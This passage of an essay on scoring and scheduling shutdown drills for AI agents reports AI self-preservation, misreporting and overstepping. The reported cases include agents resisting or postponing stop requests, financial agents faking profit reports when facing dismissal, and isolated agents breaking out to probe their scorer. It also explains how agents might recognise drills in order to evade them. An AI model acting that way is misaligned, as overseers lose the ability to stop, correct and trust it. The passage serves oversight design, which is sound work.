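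The model must be able to avoid a drill and must sometimes do so from the start, because training can't strengthen behaviour that never occurs. If one run in 1,000 obstructs, and GRPO compares eight attempts at a time, only about one group in 125 contains an obstructive run to learn from. Researchers may therefore have to start with a model that already obstructs occasionally. The drills must also be long enough that avoiding them clearly raises the task total. If totals vary by 20 tasks from run to run for other reasons, the nine tasks that obstruction gains in the running example are hard to distinguish from that variation.

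After training, the tests should include kinds of interruption the model hasn't met, or they will show only whether it has memorised the drills. They should give the model a chance to prevent a request, which ShutdownMod doesn't, and a chance to provoke one, in case the credit is too generous. They should also repeat Rajamanoharan and Nanda's control, in which the request arrives after the task is finished, to distinguish a learned dislike of stopping from a reluctance to leave work undone. Researchers also need to compare how well the versions work without interruptions, because a model that does less work loses less when a drill interrupts it.

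Resistance rates may be small, and researchers need about 2,300 test runs of each version to tell a 1% rate from a 2% rate by the usual statistical standards. They also have to train each version several times, because two training runs with identical settings can produce different habits. Researchers can't tell from a single trained model whether its habits came from the score or from chance, however many times they test it.

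A simpler first step would use Højmark and colleagues' method. Researchers could give one copy of a model documents describing a grader that counts hours spent in drills against it, give another copy documents describing a grader that excludes those hours, and then interrupt both. If the two copies resisted equally, that would suggest their resistance has little to do with how they expect drills to be scored. The test wouldn't show how scoring changes a model's behavior during training.

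## How drills can be scheduled, labelled and recorded

Operators need to practise stopping their agents before those experiments are done. They can borrow parts of a procedure from other fields. Medical researchers assign treatments at random, service contracts exclude planned maintenance from uptime, and process plants train people to shut equipment down in a safe order. It is an inference that these practices can be applied to an AI agent's score, and none of the studies described so far tests the combination.

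### Drawing the times

Operators should choose drill times at random before a run begins. The times then can't depend on how the work is going, which makes it fair to delete interrupted runs. Someone who picks the time during a run will tend to choose a quiet hour, or one when the agent seems to be behaving oddly.

Holding exactly one drill in every run, even at a random time, lets the agent predict the drill better as the run goes on and leaves the operators without an undisturbed run for comparison. Suppose the operators divide a 40-hour run into 20 two-hour slots and hold the drill in one of them, chosen at random. At the start, the chance of a drill in the next slot is 5%. If no drill has happened by the time two slots remain, the chance is 50%, and if only one slot remains, it is 100%.

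A better method is to draw separately for each slot, with a 5% chance of a drill each time. The average is still one drill per run, but the chance of a drill in the next slot never changes. About 36% of runs have no drill, 38% have one and 26% have two or more. Orseau and Armstrong's framework also samples interruptions independently at each step.

Operators will sometimes have a good reason to postpone a drill, such as when the agent is halfway through a payroll transfer. But if they can skip a drill whenever the work looks important, an agent can avoid drills by looking busy. A postponed drill should therefore take place at the first safe moment, even if that is in the next run. Suppose the agent gives up one task to start a long job, and this moves a drill from hour 20 to hour 24. It still loses ten tasks to the drill, so it finishes 189. With a credit of ten, it scores 199, one less than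 if the drill had happened on time.

If the random draw selects a run for a drill and the agent prevents the drill, the run should still count as selected. Medical researchers follow the same rule when they analyse patients by their randomly assigned group, whether or not the patients took the treatment.

Holding a drill between runs avoids the scoring problem, because the agent has no work to lose. Operators can test the switch often this way, but they learn little about how the agent would respond to an interruption, since models that resisted shutdown in the middle of a task complied once the task was finished. Operators can keep the random draw for drills that interrupt work.

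### Deciding which stops were drills

Service contracts show why labels matter. Many require an online service to be available for a set share of each month, such as 99.9%, excluding planned maintenance. In a 720-hour month, a two-hour failure lowers availability to 718/720, or 99.72%, which breaches the contract. If the provider labels the failure as planned maintenance, those two hours are excluded and availability becomes 718/718, or 100%. Contracts often require providers to announce maintenance in advance, which prevents them from relabelling a failure afterwards.

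An agent's owner is also tempted to mislabel stops. If operators stop the agent at hour 20 because it has been skipping checks, the owner can call the stop a drill, which removes the fault from the agent's record and earns it a credit of 100 tasks. An operator who wants to get rid of a version can report drills as stops for cause.

Operators can't announce an unexpected drill to the agent, but they can give an outsider the list of times drawn for drills before the run. A stop then counts as a drill if its time is on the list, so nobody has to judge afterwards whether it was one. If the agent is doing something wrong when a drill begins, the stop still counts as a drill, and the fault goes into a separate record.

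Stops that are not on the list need an investigation. Any fault it finds can count against the agent. If it finds none, the operators can credit the lost time as they would for a drill, so that the agent isn't penalized for their mistake. California published proposals in November 2026 that include a similar step for state-ordered shutdowns. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state's emergency services office would investigate after every such order and update its safety guidance.

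The outsider who holds the list must be independent of the developer, which is hard to arrange if the developer pays them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Under the Californian proposals, state officials might assign evaluations to auditors instead of letting companies hire them. The same arrangement would work for whoever labels drills.

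The agent shouldn't be able to read the list or recognise a drill from the request. A digital signature like the one Biyani and colleagues used identifies the sender of a request but not the reason for it, so drills and stops for cause can carry the same signature and wording. Operators can still be honest with the agent by telling it that some stops are drills, that drills don't lower its score, and that it will learn only afterwards which stops were drills.

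### Keeping three records

Operators can keep the results in three separate records.

| Record | What it contains | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Task score | Finished work, with a credit for drills | Training and comparing versions |
| Conduct in drills | Whether the agent stopped in time, whether anything kept running, whether it tried to delay or prevent the drill | Pass or fail |
| Stops for cause | What the agent was doing and what the investigation found | Correcting faults |

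If operators added conduct during drills to the task score, an agent could make up for resisting a drill by finishing more tasks. Requiring every version to pass a separate conduct check prevents this.

A fixed pass condition also avoids the problems of rewarding ever better conduct. If each well-handled drill earned five points, the agent would gain by provoking drills. If faster stops earned more points, it would gain by saving its work constantly and accepting only short jobs. An agent that spent six minutes of every hour on such preparations would finish 180 tasks instead of 200, and an agent that did nothing could stop fastest. If the condition is that all activity must end within five minutes, an agent gains nothing by stopping sooner.

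A pass condition still gives an agent some reason to avoid a drill it expects to fail. Operators can reduce this incentive by counting a drawn drill that the agent evades as a failure.

The conduct record should be based on what the agent did rather than what it said. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, only 17% of the non-compliant responses on the programming benchmark SWE-bench and 29% on Terminal-Bench openly postponed or refused the request. Most of the others issued the next command for the task. In the recorded developer conversations, however, 18.5% of the non-compliant responses agreed to stop and didn't ask for more time, but chose the option to postpone. Someone has to review such cases, since the agent may only have misunderstood the options.

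A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. An agent that resists one drill in 100 has a 60% chance of passing 50 drills in a row. Operators need about 300 drills without a failure before they can say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. At one drill a week, that would take almost six years. Operators can reach that number much faster with replayed tests like those of Biyani and colleagues, but these tests don't cover an agent's attempts to prevent a request from being made.

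### Unfinished work after a shutdown

Suppose a shutdown drill stops an agent after it has done 60% of a job that counts as ten tasks, and a second agent finishes the job. The first agent loses credit by being stopped if the second gets credit for all ten tasks, but the second has no reason to take over the job if all the credit goes to the first.

Under a neutral score, the first agent gets credit for the ten tasks it would have finished and the second for the four it did finish. The credits total 14, although the two agents completed only ten tasks' worth of work. The owner can therefore use credited scores to compare policies, but needs a separate count of finished work for invoices and planning. The credit must also be based on an estimate of what the agent would have finished, not on the jobs it had open, because otherwise the agent could raise its score by opening ten jobs at once.

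When a drill passes a task from one agent to another, the first agent may leave poor notes, and the second then has to repeat some of the work. Deducting the repeated work from the first agent's score would give an agent that keeps poor notes a reason to avoid drills. Operators can instead inspect saved work at random moments in all runs, and deduct for missing notes whether or not a drill takes place.

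### Rollback and the choice between versions

Rollback plans are an established practice. *The Law of Stop*, a study by the legal scholar Oren Perez, notes that the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 includes one in its non-binding guidance on handling failures.

A neutral training reward doesn't help if the owner then keeps whichever version finishes more tasks. Suppose developers credit drills correctly in training, but one version in ten still obstructs them, perhaps because of something it learned earlier. In a run with a drill, compliant versions finish 190 tasks on average and obstructive ones finish 199. If totals vary by chance with a standard deviation of 20 tasks, an obstructive version beats a compliant one in 62% of comparisons. An owner who pairs versions at random, keeps the winner of each pair and copies it will have mostly obstructive versions after ten rounds.

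Comparing versions on the credited score fixes this, because compliance then scores 200 and obstruction 199. With the same variation, the compliant version wins only slightly more than half of the comparisons, but selection no longer favours obstruction.

Crediting drills doesn't protect a version that really is slower, nor should it. Rolling back a version because of a low score isn't a drill, and crediting drills doesn't make that rollback neutral. A policy with a stake in staying in place still has a reason to inflate its score, like the financial agents that faked profit reports when they faced dismissal. Operators can weaken this incentive by choosing between versions on separate tests that the policy can't alter.

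Every rollback drill should also end with the newer version restored, however well the older one did. If the older version could permanently replace it by doing well, the newer one would have an incentive to make its work hard to take over, for instance by saving files in a format the older version can't read. The conduct record for a rollback should therefore include whether the older version could continue the work. Tasks the older version finishes go into its own record, while the newer version gets credit for what it would have done without the drill.

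### Work with fewer tools

In the running example, the agent completes two fewer tasks an hour during a ten-hour quarantine from an outside network, or 20 fewer in total. Operators can correct for this by crediting it with two tasks for each quarantined hour. An agent that keeps working then scores 200 (150 tasks outside the quarantine, 30 during it and 20 in credit), while one that does nothing during the quarantine scores 170. Raising any total below 200 to 200 would work less well, because the agent could then do nothing for ten hours without lowering its score.

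This assumes that tasks can't wait. If they can, the agent can do local work during the quarantine and leave the network tasks for later. It then finishes all 200 tasks, and the credit raises its score to 220, so it gains by provoking a quarantine. The credit therefore has to come from comparing randomly quarantined runs with undisturbed runs of similar work. Where agents can rearrange their tasks freely, the credit will be close to zero. The comparison should use other agents' runs, because if it used the agent's own, the agent could raise its future credit by working badly in quarantine.

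Tasks that the agent finishes by getting around the quarantine should earn no credit and count as a failure of conduct. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another. As *The Law of Stop* recounts, the agents found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. Because agents can break isolation to learn how they are scored, the scoring code, the drill schedule and the labels all have to be out of their reach.

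### Stops with notice

An agent that knows when it will be stopped can save its work, write handover notes and avoid starting anything it can't finish. Orseau and Armstrong thought getting agents to do this "may require a completely different solution". Neither their learning rule nor an exact credit gives an agent a reason to plan for a stop.

Evaluators could divide each total by the highest total possible for a run with the same stops, as suggested earlier for neutral agents. An undisturbed run can complete at most 201 tasks with the four-hour batch from the earlier example, and a run with the announced drill can complete at most 190.

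| What the agent does | Tasks finished | Best possible | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works normally and allows the stop | 190 | 190 | 1.000 |
| Starts the batch and allows the stop | 186 | 190 | 0.979 |
| Starts the batch and obstructs the stop | 200 | 201 | 0.995 |

The agent now does best by planning for the stop and allowing it. But a small error in the best possible total can still reverse this result, so the method suits work where operators have many earlier runs to compare.

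Stopping without notice can be dangerous. *The Law of Stop* points out that an abrupt stop in a chemical plant can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the equipment down in order. Stopping an AI agent halfway through moving money between accounts carries a similar risk. The agent's operators can give it five minutes to save and hand over its work, on condition that it starts nothing new. Biyani and colleagues counted every postponement as non-compliance, which suits an order to stop at once but not one that allows time for a handover. Other drills should come without notice, because a stop for cause may not allow any. A random draw can decide which drills give notice.

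### Agents that recognise a drill

If an agent behaves well only when it recognises a drill, its conduct record is no evidence of how it will behave in a real stop. Volkswagen similarly programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and reduce emissions during them. People planned that deception, as *The Law of Stop* observes, whereas a capable AI agent might work against its own overseers.

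Biyani and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Needham and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues, on models that recognise tests and change their behaviour. They had outside judges assess how easy their own 2026 tests were to recognise, and the judges found those built from real developers' conversations harder to recognise than those built from benchmark tasks. Drills during ordinary work should therefore be harder to recognise than staged ones, although the agent may notice clues that the judges missed.

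An agent that recognises a test doesn't always behave better. In the 2025 tests, when Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply, it often suspected that the task was a puzzle. A drill that looks artificial may therefore make an agent seem better or worse than it is.

An AI can recognise a drill by its regular timing, its unusual wording, or the absence of any problem. Scheduling drills at random times solves the first problem. For the second, operators can use all the wordings they would use in an emergency, which also uncovers more resistance. In the recorded developer conversations, Qwen resisted 18.2% of plain requests to stop, three times its average in those conversations, so operators who used another wording could have missed most of that resistance. The third is the hardest to solve because stops for cause usually come when something is wrong, and operators can't imitate that without staging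 a false incident.

An agent has to recognise drills very reliably to hide its resistance for long. An agent that resists every real stop and mistakes one drill in 20 for a real stop has only an 8% chance of passing 50 drills. To have an even chance, it must recognise almost 99% of them. But if developers train the agent on its failures in drills, it may learn to recognise drills better instead of learning to stop, so they should keep some kinds of drill out of training and use them only for testing.

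Operators can also compare an agent's behaviour in drills with its behaviour in stops for cause. A large difference is a warning but not proof, because stops for cause are rare and tend to happen in runs that were already going badly.

### What laws and company rules ask of developers

Current rules cover whether people can stop an AI system, but not how a stop affects its score. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk. *The Law of Stop* criticises the Act for not specifying who may order a suspension, on what evidence, and when the system may run again.

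Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company frameworks on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and only three of those provide for stopping a system in operation: the AI Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese law. None of the frontier developers' safety frameworks provides for halting a model that is already running.

Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents from a public database of harm involving AI. After screening, 1,213 incidents remained, and in 972 of them (80%) nothing stopped the system. In 340 of these, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something was missing, usually the legal authority to order it. For agents that act with little supervision, the missing element was usually technical.

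The figures are approximate because the two models agreed on what had stopped a system in about 80% of cases, but on whether a stop would have been feasible in only about 60%. The database also contains few stops that prevented harm, because these rarely make the news. Even so, the 340 unused stops suggest that drills should test people as well as agents. *The Law of Stop* gives the example of a man trapped at the foot of an escalator near Boston in February 2026, where passengers walked by for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button.

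California has gone furthest towards requiring regular tests. On September 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order asking experts to recommend changes to state law, including an emergency switch for the most advanced models and ongoing verification by an independent organisation that it works (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026). The order didn't itself require companies to install a switch (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully.

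The experts' recommendations followed in November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists verified shutdown procedures and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Wiblin adds in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies would have to look for ways a shutdown could fail, for example if the model resists or copies itself elsewhere, or if outsiders reach the controls. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that the procedures also include halting training, disabling agents and restricting access to systems, and that independent bodies would test the procedures periodically.

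None of the recommendations is law yet. The legislature returns on December 7, and Wiblin notes that a law passed in 2027 would by default take effect only in January 2028. If one passes, developers will have to hold drills regularly, and how they score them will matter more. But the published summaries of the recommendations don't mention scoring, so a developer could pass every inspection while training its models on a score that counts each drill as lost work.

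Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct comes closest to addressing this question. It ranks human control above finishing a task and requires models to accept shutdown, THE Journal reported in September 2026. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Developers who train a model to follow such a ranking must still decide how many tasks to record for a run that includes a drill, because a model can talk its operators out of a drill without disobeying an order.
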